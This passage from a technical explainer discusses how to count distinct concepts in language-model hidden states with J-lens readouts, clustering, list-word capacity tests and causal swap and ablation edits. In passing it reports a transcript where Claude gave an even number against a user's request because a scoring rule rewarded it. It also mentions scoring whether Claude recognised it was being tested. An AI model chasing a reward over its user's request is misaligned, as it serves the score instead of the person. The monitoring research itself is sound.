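The pursuit first picks one of the two directions, which accounts for 90 percent of the state's squared length, and then the other, which accounts for the remaining 10 percent. After refitting, both have a weight of 0.53 and the reconstruction is perfect, but it uses two directions for one idea. The random control wouldn't remove the second direction, because 10 percent is far more than the 0.5 percent that the best of 100,000 random directions explains.

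The overcount grows with more tokens. If 25 token vectors all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another and a state points along their sum, the first vector the pursuit picks explains 52 percent of the state's squared length, and m vectors together explain 1.04 × m/(m + 1) of it. The thirteenth vector adds 0.57 percent and the fourteenth adds 0.495 percent. With a chance level of 0.5 percent, the occupancy is 13, although the state consists of a single direction.

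A larger set of directions could fix this if it included one for deceit. Otherwise, someone has to group the tokens after the decomposition.

### Clustering J-lens vectors

The most direct way to group tokens is to cluster their vectors. The procedure scales all the vectors at a given layer to length 1, computes the cosine of every pair, and joins the most similar pair. It then keeps joining the next most similar tokens or groups until no remaining similarity exceeds a threshold. The number of groups left is the count of concepts.

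The result depends on how one measures the similarity of two groups. Suppose "fake" and "mock" have a cosine of 0.7, "mock" and "tease" also have 0.7, and "fake" and "tease" have only 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, a rule that compares the closest members puts all three in one group, because "mock" links the other two. A rule that uses the average joins "fake" and "mock" first, then leaves "tease" separate because its average similarity to that pair is 0.45. The average is usually better for readouts, since words with two meanings are common and each one can link unrelated groups.

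Clustering also gives each token a single vector per layer, whatever the text. The vector for "mock" averages over contexts about exams, imitations and ridicule, so a cluster based on it will be the same in all of them.

### An effective number of directions

A formula can summarise the overlap without a threshold. For n vectors of length 1, take the cosine of every vector with every vector, including itself, then square the results and add them up. The effective number is n² divided by that sum. If every pair of different vectors has the same cosine r, this becomes

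effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

For perpendicular vectors r is 0 and the effective number is n. For identical vectors r is 1 and the effective number is 1. With 25 vectors, the values in between fall quickly:

| Cosine of each pair | Effective number of 25 vectors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even a moderate overlap makes 25 vectors equivalent to a handful of perpendicular ones. The result measures how widely the vectors spread, not the number of ideas.

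Suppose 25 tokens form two unrelated groups of 12 and 13, with a cosine of 0.7 between tokens in the same group and 0 between tokens in different groups. The squared cosines add up to 25 + 0.49 × (12 × 11 + 13 × 12), or about 166, so the effective number is 625/166, or about 3.8. This is higher than 2 because the tokens in each group are similar but not identical, so each group contributes about 1.9. Clustering with a threshold of 0.5 would find two groups.

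The formula can also undercount. The directions for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B, mentioned earlier, had a cosine of 0.943. Their effective number is 2/(1 + 0.89), or 1.06, although the measurements showed that they were different. And because the formula squares the cosines, two vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions count as nearly one. The formula is most useful for comparisons, such as whether the active tokens in one passage overlap more than those in another.

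### How much overlap to expect by chance

A similarity threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated tokens are. If one strong response mode contributes to almost every token's vector, even two tokens picked at random will have a positive cosine. If that cosine is typically 0.3, 25 unrelated tokens will have an effective number of about 7.9. Finding that 25 active tokens amount to about eight directions would therefore reflect similarity across the whole vocabulary rather than anything specific to those tokens.

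The comparison should therefore use random token sets of the same size as the real set, with vectors from the same layer. One draws many such sets, computes the effective number or the number of clusters for each, and checks whether the real set's value falls outside their range. The random tokens should also resemble the real ones, since a set full of punctuation and word fragments is a poor match for a readout of English words.

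Even a strict threshold for pairs links some tokens by chance. Among 25 tokens there are 300 pairs, so if 5 percent of random pairs exceed the threshold, about 15 will be linked by chance. With the closest-member rule, a few such links are enough to join several groups.

Gurnee and colleagues used a control of this kind when they turned a group of tokens into a score for whether Claude recognised that it was in a test. They averaged the log-probabilities of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They then compared the score with the results of another method, which describes hidden states in sentences. A position that the other method had flagged scored higher than an unflagged one 85 percent of the time. The two words therefore measured the recognition fairly well, as one would expect if the other words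 on the list were largely redundant, but Gurnee and colleagues expect a larger set of words to work better.

Results that favour larger groups need the same caution. In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, Huang and Wang read each concept through a set of tokens instead of its name alone. When they swapped one concept for another in the hidden states, larger sets generally changed the models' answers more. This fits the idea that each token's vector covers only part of a concept. But swapping a larger set also alters more of the hidden state, so a fair test would compare each set with an equal number of random tokens.

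Huang and Wang also average the states from a set of ordinary photographs and subtract this average from the image states themselves before reading them. Without this step, the same uninformative tokens ranked near the top for different pictures and pushed down the name of the object. In a text model, a similar step could remove tokens that appear in every readout and would otherwise seem related to every other token.

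As a control for grouping by meaning, Zheng and Shani trained one version of each model with randomly assigned synonyms. On new text, the models trained with real synonyms gave higher probability to the correct word and its synonyms than the control models did, so the benefit came from the groupings and not just from spreading credit over more words.

### Grouping tokens that vary together

Cosines are the same in every text, so they can't show whether two tokens express one idea in use. That requires many hidden states. Take "fake" and "fraud" again, and compare passages that should separate them. A forged invoice is both fake and fraudulent, a plastic houseplant is only fake, and insider trading is fraud without anything fake. The weights from a decomposition might follow either of these invented patterns:

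| Passage | If deceit is one idea: fake, fraud | If they are two ideas: fake, fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Plastic houseplant | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0 |
| Insider trading | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.8 |

The first passage is the same in both patterns, so it doesn't help distinguish them. In the one-idea pattern, the two weights always rise and fall together, so one number per passage describes both, while the other pattern requires two numbers. Ordinary texts may contain very few passages like the last two, in which case the weights will look linked whichever pattern is right.

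Correlating tokens by whether the decomposition selects them together misses spelling variants such as "fake" and "fak", which rarely appear in the same decomposition. The most redundant tokens would therefore look unrelated, so one should normalise the list before measuring correlations.

Correlating the raw lens scores has the opposite fault, because it can make two tokens look like one idea even if the model uses them independently. If the true amounts of "fake" and "fraud" vary independently with equal variance, but their vectors have a cosine of 0.8, the correlation between their scores is 2 × 0.8/(1 + 0.8²), or about 0.98.

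Fitting both weights together for every state corrects for the overlap, but this is as sensitive to errors as the correction for two overlapping probes. If two tokens have nearly identical directions, even an unlimited amount of ordinary text may not be enough to tell them apart.

Co-occurrence rates also have to be compared with a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals. At positions where words for one topic were among the top ten tokens, words for the other were also there 46 percent of the time. When they took the two topics from separate prompts and compared the same kinds of positions, the figure was 53 percent. The two sets of words appeared together slightly less often than expected by chance, so there is no reason to merge them.

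### Judgement by people or models

Both the list of 28 and the earlier grouping of "21", "twent", "26" and "29" into one step of a calculation came from people's judgement. Judgement is often the only practical way to group tokens in a single readout, because clustering by co-occurrence needs thousands of states. People can also use the context. For example, a reader who knows that a passage is about a staged scenario will understand "experi" correctly.

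Language models can do the same work at scale. Gurnee and colleagues gave J-lens readouts to an automated auditor, which had to assess claims about what Claude was representing in a transcript. They told the auditor to expect one idea to appear as many related words, and to look for that family of words instead of one exact term. They also told it to trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers or at neighbouring positions. Such repetition makes a token less likely to be noise, but it is no reason to count the idea more than once.

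The auditor had trouble grouping tokens that weren't obviously related. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but Claude gave an even one after seeing a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers. The readouts included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". These tokens might all reflect one idea, that Claude was being scored, or they might be separate associations. The auditor called the evidence that Claude was aware of being scored weak and ambiguous.

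The standard for accepting synonyms affects the count. Zheng and Shani found that their judging model gave different answers on different runs, so they ran it three times and kept every synonym it accepted at least once. This produces larger groups, and therefore fewer concepts, than keeping only the synonyms accepted in all three runs. Reporting both counts would show how much the result depends on borderline cases.

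Judges also need to see random sets of tokens, without knowing which sets are random, because people and language models are good at finding a theme in a list of words. If a judge says that a quarter of the random sets each express a single idea, the same judgment about a real readout is weak evidence that its tokens express one idea.

The main weakness of judgement is that it groups tokens by what the words mean rather than by the model's states. A judge will merge "fake" and "sham" because they mean the same to people, even if the model's states differ for the two words, and may keep "ocean" and "fish" apart even if the model never separates them.

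### Grouping hidden states

Another method is to group the hidden states instead of the tokens. Specht and colleagues did this because some concepts follow curves or fill several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, form a circle. If a cluster follows the curve, we count such a concept once.

For each layer, they took the hidden states at 100,000 token positions and compressed them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They then clustered the points with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and labels the remaining points as noise. Each state received a degree of membership in each cluster, so it could belong partly to several.

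The median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was 45 percent. The share fell from about 65 percent in the early layers to about 40 percent in the later ones, where abstract content is more common. The method therefore found no concept at more than half of the positions, which seems more likely to reflect its limits than an absence of concepts. A cluster also needed at least 50 states, so rare concepts could not form one.

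Many of the clusters had little to do with the kind of ideas counted here. A language model labelled 53 percent of the clusters in Qwen3-8B as purely syntactic, reflecting only grammar, and 40 percent as semantic.

The larger problem for counting is that the method groups whole states. A state that represents both a shark and a suspicion that the text is a test has only one location, which may fall in a cluster for either concept, a cluster for the combination, or no cluster. Clustering is good at showing that several tokens or directions belong to one curved concept, but poorly suited to counting the concepts in one state.

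### What single neurons add

Neurons, the units within each layer, offer evidence about which tokens belong together inside the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes each neuron as adding a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. If that vector favours "fake", "sham" and "false", the neuron can't promote one of them without the others.

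Interpretability researchers had long regarded neurons as a poor unit of analysis because many respond to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to the output, using the J-lens to read their vectors. They judged that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

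One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows how the two views differ. It's active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John".

This supports grouping tokens that a single neuron adds together, since they are rarely unrelated. But the 1 percent figure applies to one neuron's contribution. A hidden state is the sum of contributions from many neurons, so it can contain unrelated ideas even if no neuron adds more than one idea. Grouping by token can also merge too much, as with "John", which is part of a program's name in one prompt and a person's name in the other.

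Counting active neurons would not give the number of ideas either. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time, but that is still a large number. When the researchers kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a Qwen model, leaving one always-active part of the layer untouched, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The largest model is unlikely to represent twenty times as many ideas at each token. More probably, many of its neurons contribute to the same idea and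 would need grouping, just as tokens do.

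## Measuring capacity with lists of words

Grouping the tokens in a readout requires deciding which ones express the same idea. Researchers can avoid this by controlling what the model reads. If the text is a list of unrelated words, each word supplies a separate concept, and a researcher can count how many appear in the readout at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of this kind on Claude that others could repeat.

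### How the test works

Each list contains 80 words separated by commas. Some lists take all their words from one family, such as animals, and others mix unrelated words at random. The steps are:

1. Run the model on a list and record the hidden states at every comma.
2. Apply the J-lens to those states at each workspace layer.
3. Find each list word's best rank at any of these layers. The word counts as present at that comma if its best rank is 25 or better.
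4. Keep two totals, one for the words the model has read so far and one for all 80, including those still to come.
5. Score control words that never appear in the prompt in the same way, and repeat the count with other cut-offs.

Reading only at commas keeps the current token the same, so differences between positions come from the context. The J-lens has one vector per token, so anyone repeating the test should choose words that are single tokens in their model's vocabulary.

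Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude, 14 of which are workspace layers. A word passes if it reaches the top 25 at any of those 14 layers, so it has several chances to pass by luck. The control words show how many words would pass that way.

| List | What the count includes | Words present at a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | words read so far, at any workspace layer | about six |
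| Unrelated words | words read so far, at one layer (79 percent of the depth) | one or two |
| One family | all 80 words, at any workspace layer | nearly all, within the first few items |
| Four blocks of 20 words, each from a different family | all words, at any workspace layer | mainly the current family |

### Unrelated words

In the unrelated lists, the six words present at a comma are mostly the latest ones. The number stays flat as the list continues, because older words drop out as new ones arrive.

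A word that drops out of the readout may still be available to the model. A transformer such as Claude can use attention to retrieve information from any earlier token, so, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, it doesn't need to carry everything forward in its current state. They also don't describe any instruction to remember the words. The readout shows six words when nothing requires the model to hold them, and the model might be able to hold more.

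The flat line doesn't show that the model has six slots, either. When a list adds one word per comma and the total stays constant, the average number of words present equals the average number of commas each word stays for. "About six words are present" and "each word stays for about six commas" are therefore the same finding. The model could have a fixed number of places, with each new word pushing out an old one, or words could fade after about six items whatever follows them. Neutral filler between the words would help separate these explanations. "Shark" should survive the filler if the number of places is fixed, but disappear after the usual amount of text if words fade.

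### Words from one family

After the model had read only "shark", the readout at 79 percent of the model's depth contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words dominated the readout, including many that weren't among the eight. Across the four families tested, nearly all of a family's 80 words appeared in the readout within the first few items.

The readout includes words the model hasn't read yet, which it can't be recalling. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category, using the J-lens vectors of the category's members. One idea, "animals", can therefore put dozens of tokens into the readout. A researcher who counted only the words already read would miss this, because the total would climb towards 80 as the model read the list, and the model would seem to be holding dozens of separate items.

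Another possible explanation is that the model is predicting the next item. After five animals, a sixth is likely, and almost any animal word is a reasonable guess. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the workspace layers. But prediction alone doesn't easily explain why animals the model has already read stay in the readout long after they appear in the list, since a list is unlikely to repeat them. Comparing the readout with the model's output probabilities at the same commas would show how much of the family is there because the model is predicting it. Under either explanation, the 80 words are not 80 separately remembered items.

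Counting nearly a whole family also requires combining layers. A top-25 list can hold at most 25 of the 80 words, so covering the whole family takes at least four layers. The paper describes the family as "largely present" at the single layer too, but with the same cut-off, at most 31 percent of it can be there.

### Changing the category

Gurnee and colleagues then tested a list of eight animals followed by eight colours. After one colour, colour words dominated the readout and most of the animals had disappeared from it. In the lists of four blocks, each family of words entered the readout at the start of its block, stayed throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the next block's start.

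A word can therefore persist through many later words from its own family, but only a few from other families. This counts against the simplest version of fading, in which a word disappears after a fixed number of tokens. Fading is still possible, since each new animal could be refreshing the words for all the other animals.

The blocks also help explain the unrelated lists, where almost every word changes the subject and the readout never settles on one category. The six words present may be left over from the last few subjects, which haven't fully faded when the next one appears.

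The tokens that disappear together when the category changes behave like parts of one idea. But changing the text replaces the whole subject at once, so it can't show whether the model could drop "whale" while keeping "shark".

### How pooling layers raises the count

The count rises from one or two words to six when a word is counted as present if it appears at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that Claude can store different concepts at different layers, which increases its effective capacity.

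If each of the 14 layers held one or two words and no word appeared at more than one layer, the pooled count would be between 14 and 28. The count is six, so a typical word appears at two to five layers, assuming the other layers resemble the one at 79 percent.

The same figures could also arise without any division of storage. Suppose seven recent words hover around the cut-off, and each has a 15 percent chance of reaching the top 25 at any one layer. A single layer then shows about one word on average (7 × 0.15). But if the chances at different layers are independent, the probability that a given word passes at least once is

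1 − 0.85¹⁴ = 0.90

and the pooled count is 7 × 0.90, or about six. Real layers aren't independent, because each one inherits most of its state from the layer before, but the example shows how a best-of-14 rule can turn one word into six. The control words don't fully correct for this. They get the same 14 chances, but they don't start near the cut-off as recently read words may.

A better test would follow individual words through the layers. If "shark" reliably appeared in one range of layers and "violin" in another, this would support separate storage. If each word appeared at scattered layers that changed from one list to the next, this would suggest that words were drifting across the cut-off.

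### How the cut-off can lower it

The cut-off can exclude words that the model represents. Words associated with each list word, such as "whale" and "ocean" for "shark", also take up places without adding to the count. Suppose the latest word and its associates fill 15 of the 25 places at some layer, and the previous word and its associates fill the other ten. A third word can then rank no higher than 26th, so the test scores it as absent at that layer, even though 26th is a very high rank among 100,000 tokens.

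Gurnee and colleagues varied the cut-off near the end of the lists and report that their main qualitative findings don't depend on it. This supports the contrast between related and unrelated words, but it doesn't make six a fixed quantity, because a looser cut-off could raise the count and can't lower it. The control words help estimate how much of the count is due to chance. If a looser cut-off admitted 12 words that the model had read, but also eight from a control set of the same size, only about four of the 12 would be beyond what chance explains.

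Scoring a list test by each concept's weight in a sparse decomposition, instead of its rank in the readout, would measure something different and could change the result much more. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how attention brings a hidden variable into a form the model can put into words, found a correlation of only 0.24 between the two measures. The decomposition weight was exactly zero in 90.9 percent of hidden states, but many of those states may also have ranked the concept low, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten high-ranking words would get zero weight.

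This is also why dividing the occupancy of about 25 by one or two words per layer wouldn't give a reliable number of tokens per idea. The occupancy comes from decomposing ordinary text, while the word counts come from ranks in unusual lists.

### The objection from working memory

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache objected to the figure of 25 before seeing the list results. They helped develop the theory that people become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that many brain processes share. In their account, this workspace is a bottleneck that lets people attend to only one thing at a time, which is why someone absorbed in a task can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

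They objected that 25 is far above the three or four slots of human working memory, and that reading concepts as output tokens may have inflated the count. They suggested that the contents might be better understood as a single "state of mind" than as dozens of independent items.

The paper was still changing when Dehaene and Naccache wrote this. They discussed it with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in late May and early June 2026, and the Anthropic team revised it partly in response to their questions. Their commentary italicizes findings that arrived after their first draft. In one italicized note, they cite the list experiment and conclude that the J-space holds few ideas at once, "typically one or two per layer" and about six overall.

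The experiment supports the note's main point, that many tokens can express one idea. But the note treats a count of list words as a count of ideas. Its figure of one or two is for words from unrelated lists at a single layer, and other layers may differ. The figure also leaves out every idea that isn't on the list. While reading, the model might represent that the text is a list, that the words seem random, or that someone may be testing it. The list test would also miss ideas like "halfway" and "done", which track progress through a task and appeared in the readout when Claude counted to five in another experiment.

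The figure of six has the same limitation if we treat it as the total number of ideas. It could be too high if some of the random words happen to be related, or too low if the model also represents ideas about the list as a whole.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, give a further reason to expect an undercount. In the collection of commentaries by Dehaene and colleagues, they distinguish the J-space from whatever workspace the model really uses. The real workspace might have one representation for "dog" where the vocabulary has several, which would make a count of vectors too high. But it might also represent "sheepdog", or a dog as the one biting rather than the one being bitten. If such a concept has no token of its own, the J-lens may miss it, making the measured capacity too low.

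The published paper includes the list results, but it still has the looser wording about tens of concepts in two other passages.

### Two tasks at once

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a more direct test of capacity. If the workspace is a bottleneck, asking the model to hold two concepts at once should cause interference, as doing two tasks at once does in people.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having Claude copy the sentence about the old painting again, this time while concentrating on two other things. Claude concentrated on citrus fruits and farm animals in one version, and on citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2 in the other. The J-lens readouts at the copied tokens showed which of the two each token carried.

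The readout of a single layer at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", alternated between words for citrus fruits and words for farm animals. Neither topic appeared at "on", the next word. In the arithmetic version, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the computed answer appeared at "on".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the co-occurrence rate for the two topics, given earlier, with the rate for the arithmetic version. As before, the rates are for tokens where one task's content was in the top ten, and the baseline comes from separate prompts:

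| Pair of tasks | Both present | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and arithmetic | 9% | 29% |

The two concepts shared tokens almost as often as the baseline predicts, so holding one barely affected the other. The concept and the arithmetic shared tokens only about a third as often as predicted. The arithmetic was also disrupted more overall. Its answer reached the top five somewhere in the response on 95 percent of trials when it was the only side task, and on 72 percent when the model also had to think about a concept.

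The prediction about two concepts therefore didn't hold, at least for these topics, but pairing a concept with a calculation did cause interference. Dehaene and Naccache mention only the second result in their later note, and describe it as a moderate decline in the model's performance. But the 95 and 72 percent are how often the answer appeared in the readout, not how often the model could have given the right answer if asked.

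Part of the interference might come from the top-ten cut-off. A calculation can add several numbers to the list, along with words like "arithmetic" and "equals", which could push the fruit words off the list without removing them from the hidden state. But a second family of words also takes up places on the list, and two families appeared together at nearly the baseline rate. The cut-off would explain the difference only if a calculation took up more places than a second family does.

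The result for two concepts is hard to reconcile with a single state of mind. If citrus fruits and farm animals formed one combined content, they should appear together more often than the baseline predicts. They appeared together slightly less often, which is closer to what we would expect from two separate contents that can share a token. The pair could still count as a single state of mind if such a state can contain any number of independent topics, but then being limited to one state would not limit capacity.

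This experiment also comes closer than the list test to counting ideas, because it treats "orange" and "lemon" as evidence of one topic and tests whether a second topic is present at the same time. Asking the model to concentrate on three, four or more topics would show at what number they begin to displace one another.

### Repeating the test on open models

The results on Claude need independent replication, but the best-known replications covered other parts of the study. Neel Nanda's team used Qwen 3.6 27B to test the findings on verbal reports, layer structure, instructions to think about something, and lens comparisons. In his commentary, Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory, but he doesn't accept every detail of the section that contains the capacity results. He thinks some of the evidence there may have other explanations or may not carry over to other models.

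*JLence*, a reproduction on Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, tested six of the headline findings and reproduced five. It didn't test capacity, but it does show that people can run the list test without a data centre. Computing the Jacobians for every layer on a single Mac took about 90 seconds for the smallest model and 20 minutes for the largest. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers readouts from Qwen online, which is enough to try a few lists by hand.

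Smaller models may need more careful controls. In one of the *JLence* experiments, replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" was meant to affect only questions about France. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it also changed the answer for the capital of Germany from Berlin to Beijing. The "France" direction seems to have acted partly as a direction for European countries. In such a model, two European countries on the same list would not be unrelated words, and reading one could make the other count as present.

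The pooled figure will also depend on how many layers a model has. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, and about 35 of them fall between 38 and 92 percent of the depth. Using all 35 would give each word 35 chances to pass instead of 14. For a fair comparison with Claude, a replication should sample the same number of layers and also report the single-layer counts.

Measuring looped models takes even more care. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that Ouro rebuilds its workspace content in each of its four loops. A lens aimed at the model's final state showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops, so a list test with that lens would find almost no words there. But lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards.

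## Testing independence by changing the hidden state

Two contents are independent if each can change without affecting the other or the behaviour that depends on the other. A change of topic can't show whether a model could drop "whale" and keep "shark", so researchers edit the hidden state directly and observe what the model does.

The test has to run in both directions. Suppose a model has read about a forged invoice, and its readout contains "fake" and "fraud". One can ask whether the document is genuine, which should depend on "fake", and whether someone cheated the customer, which should depend on "fraud". Editing each content in turn could have these results:

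| Editing "fake" changes | Editing "fraud" changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| only the answer about the document | only the answer about cheating | two independent contents |
| both answers | both answers | facets of one idea |
| both answers | only the answer about cheating | the model works out "fraud" from "fake" |
| neither answer | neither answer | the model doesn't use them, or has copies elsewhere |

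These explanations assume that each edit changes only its target. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states the principle that changing one causal mechanism should not influence any other. Perpendicular directions don't guarantee this, because later layers can compute one content from another. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore calls two directions representationally independent only if removing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged in the model's hidden states.

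### Steering, ablation and swaps

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues edit hidden states in three ways. Steering adds a multiple of a concept's vector v:

h ← h + α·v

Ablation removes everything that lies along the vector. If d is v scaled to length 1, the edit is

h ← h − (h·d)·d

A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are their vectors:

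c = V⁺h, then h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the two weights, c, that best reproduce the state from the two vectors, and σ swaps those weights. The part of the state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

The weights correct for overlap. If the vectors for "fake" and "fraud" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, the state 2 × fake + 1 × fraud has scores of 2.8 and 2.6, but its weights are 2 and 1. Swapping the weights gives 1 × fake + 2 × fraud.

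### What the swaps changed

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the readout contained "Soccer". When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" at every token position, the model named rugby instead. Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88 percent of trials. In the three open models that Wang and Reid tested, the figure ranged from 69 to 98 percent.

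This is expected, because a J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word. Swaps are better evidence when they change an answer that contains neither of the swapped words. When the model was asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a rhyming couplet, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" also changed the word before it, so the ending went from "coming fight" to "morning light".

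The Spanish passages mentioned earlier gave more varied results. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question and tried several tasks:

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
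| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage, which now includes a French sentence, switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question on nearly every trial and had little effect on the last two tasks. Dehaene and Naccache see this as support for their theory, in which routine processing doesn't need the workspace.

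By the causal criterion, the content that lets the model name Spanish is separate from whatever lets it write Spanish. A two-way test would also need an edit that makes the model continue in French while it still names the language as Spanish. The location of the edit also matters, because the swap left the passage's own hidden states unchanged and the model could still use them to continue the text.

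### One swap, several answers

The same edit can also change answers to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the model's hidden state on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each as if it were about China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the answer matching the new concept first on 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Wang and Reid got 80 of 192 with Qwen3.6-27B.

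The vector for "France" might already contain some of "Paris" and "French", in which case these words would be aspects of one concept. Or it might contain only the country, and later layers would compute the capital or the language when a prompt requires it.

Timing helps decide between them. If swapping "France" worked because it also brought in part of the answer, it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer directly. But on two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. This favours the view that later layers compute the answers.

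The result may not hold for every model or question. Nanda describes an alternative in which the model adds "capital city" to a general representation of Frenchness and gets Paris without first computing "France". He thinks the timing makes this unlikely in Claude. But when his team tried two-step questions on Qwen, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects the questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be linearly related.

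Each of these prompts asked for one fact, so the model may never have held the capital, the language and the continent at the same time. If a readout contained both "France" and "Paris", a researcher could replace "Paris" with "Beijing" in the hidden state and ask the model for the language. If the answer were still French, "Paris" would be a separate concept that the model had derived from "France". An auditor could then count it separately, but shouldn't treat it as independent evidence that the model was thinking about France.

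When a swap fails, it's hard to know why. Gurnee and colleagues found that failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present. Overlap between the vectors may also matter. In Ouro, one of the looped models, Wang and Reid's swaps succeeded as follows:

| Category | Average cosine between its vectors | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.36 | 33 of 48 |
| Animals | 0.39 | 24 of 48 |
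| Months | 0.67 | 16 of 48 |
| Numbers | 0.64 | 0 of 48 |

The two categories with more overlap did worse, but four categories are too few to show that overlap was the cause.

### Why ablation can make two contents look like one

Ablating one concept also removes part of any concept whose vector overlaps with it. In the state 2 × fake + 1 × fraud, projecting out "fake" subtracts 2.8 × fake and leaves fraud − 0.8 × fake. The fraud score falls from 2.6 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or by 86 percent, although fraud was a separate component of the state. If both answers about the invoice changed, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the two words express one idea.

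One remedy is to remove only the unique part of "fake", meaning the part perpendicular to "fraud":

u = (fake − 0.8 × fraud) / 0.6

Dividing by 0.6 gives u a length of 1. The state has a component of 1.2 along u, and removing it leaves 2.6 × fraud. A third option is to subtract the weight of "fake", which is 2. The three edits compare as follows:

| Edit | Resulting state | Score of "fake" | Score of "fraud" |
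|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × fake + 1 × fraud | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Project out "fake" | fraud − 0.8 × fake | 0 | 0.36 |
| Subtract 2 × fake | 1 × fraud | 0.8 | 1 |
| Remove the unique part of "fake" | 2.6 × fraud | 2.08 | 2.6 |

Only the last edit preserves the fraud score, but it lowers the fake score by only a quarter because the two vectors are so similar. Bringing the fake score to zero without changing the fraud score would require subtracting 4.67 × u. The whole state has a length of only 2.86, so an edit that large could produce a state unlike those that normally occur in the model.

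The best edit also depends on how later layers read the state. If they use the inner product with "fraud", removing the unique part of "fake" leaves that value unchanged. If they use the concept weights, which correct for overlap, removing the unique part raises the weight of "fraud" from 1 to 2.6, while subtracting 2 × fake leaves it at 1. We rarely know which applies, so it makes sense to try both edits.

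### A two-way test

A test of "fake" and "fraud" could go as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour for each concept that doesn't require the model to say the word.
2. Remove the unique part of "fake" and measure both behaviours.
3. Go back to the original state, remove the unique part of "fraud", and measure both again.
4. Remove both vectors together.
5. Repeat the measurements with control edits of the same size.
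6. Check both scores at later layers to see whether the model has restored what the edits removed.

The behaviours shouldn't depend on the words themselves because, as Nanda points out, editing a token's vector may simply make the model more or less likely to say that token. Gurnee and colleagues took a related precaution when they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, keeping the vector for any token among the model's ten most likely outputs.

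Each removal must be compared with a control edit of the same size, because the two removals usually change the state by different amounts. In the example, removing the unique part of "fake" changes the state by a length of 1.2, while the same edit for "fraud" changes it by 0.6. If only the "fake" edit has an effect, that may be because it is twice as large. Edits of lengths 1.2 and 0.6 in random directions would show how much disruption to expect from size alone.

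A third, unrelated question is useful too. In the small Gemma model described earlier, swapping "France" for "China" also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing. The swap would have looked precise if the test had included only questions about France.

Testing 25 tokens would mean editing the unique part of each and measuring the effect on 25 behaviours, one for each token, for a total of 625 results. If the tokens were independent, each edit would affect only its own behaviour. Tokens that expressed the same idea would affect the same behaviours, so they could be grouped, and the number of groups would be the number of active concepts. It is hard to find suitable behaviours, such as a question whose answer depends on "sham" but not on "fake".

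### When removing one direction changes nothing

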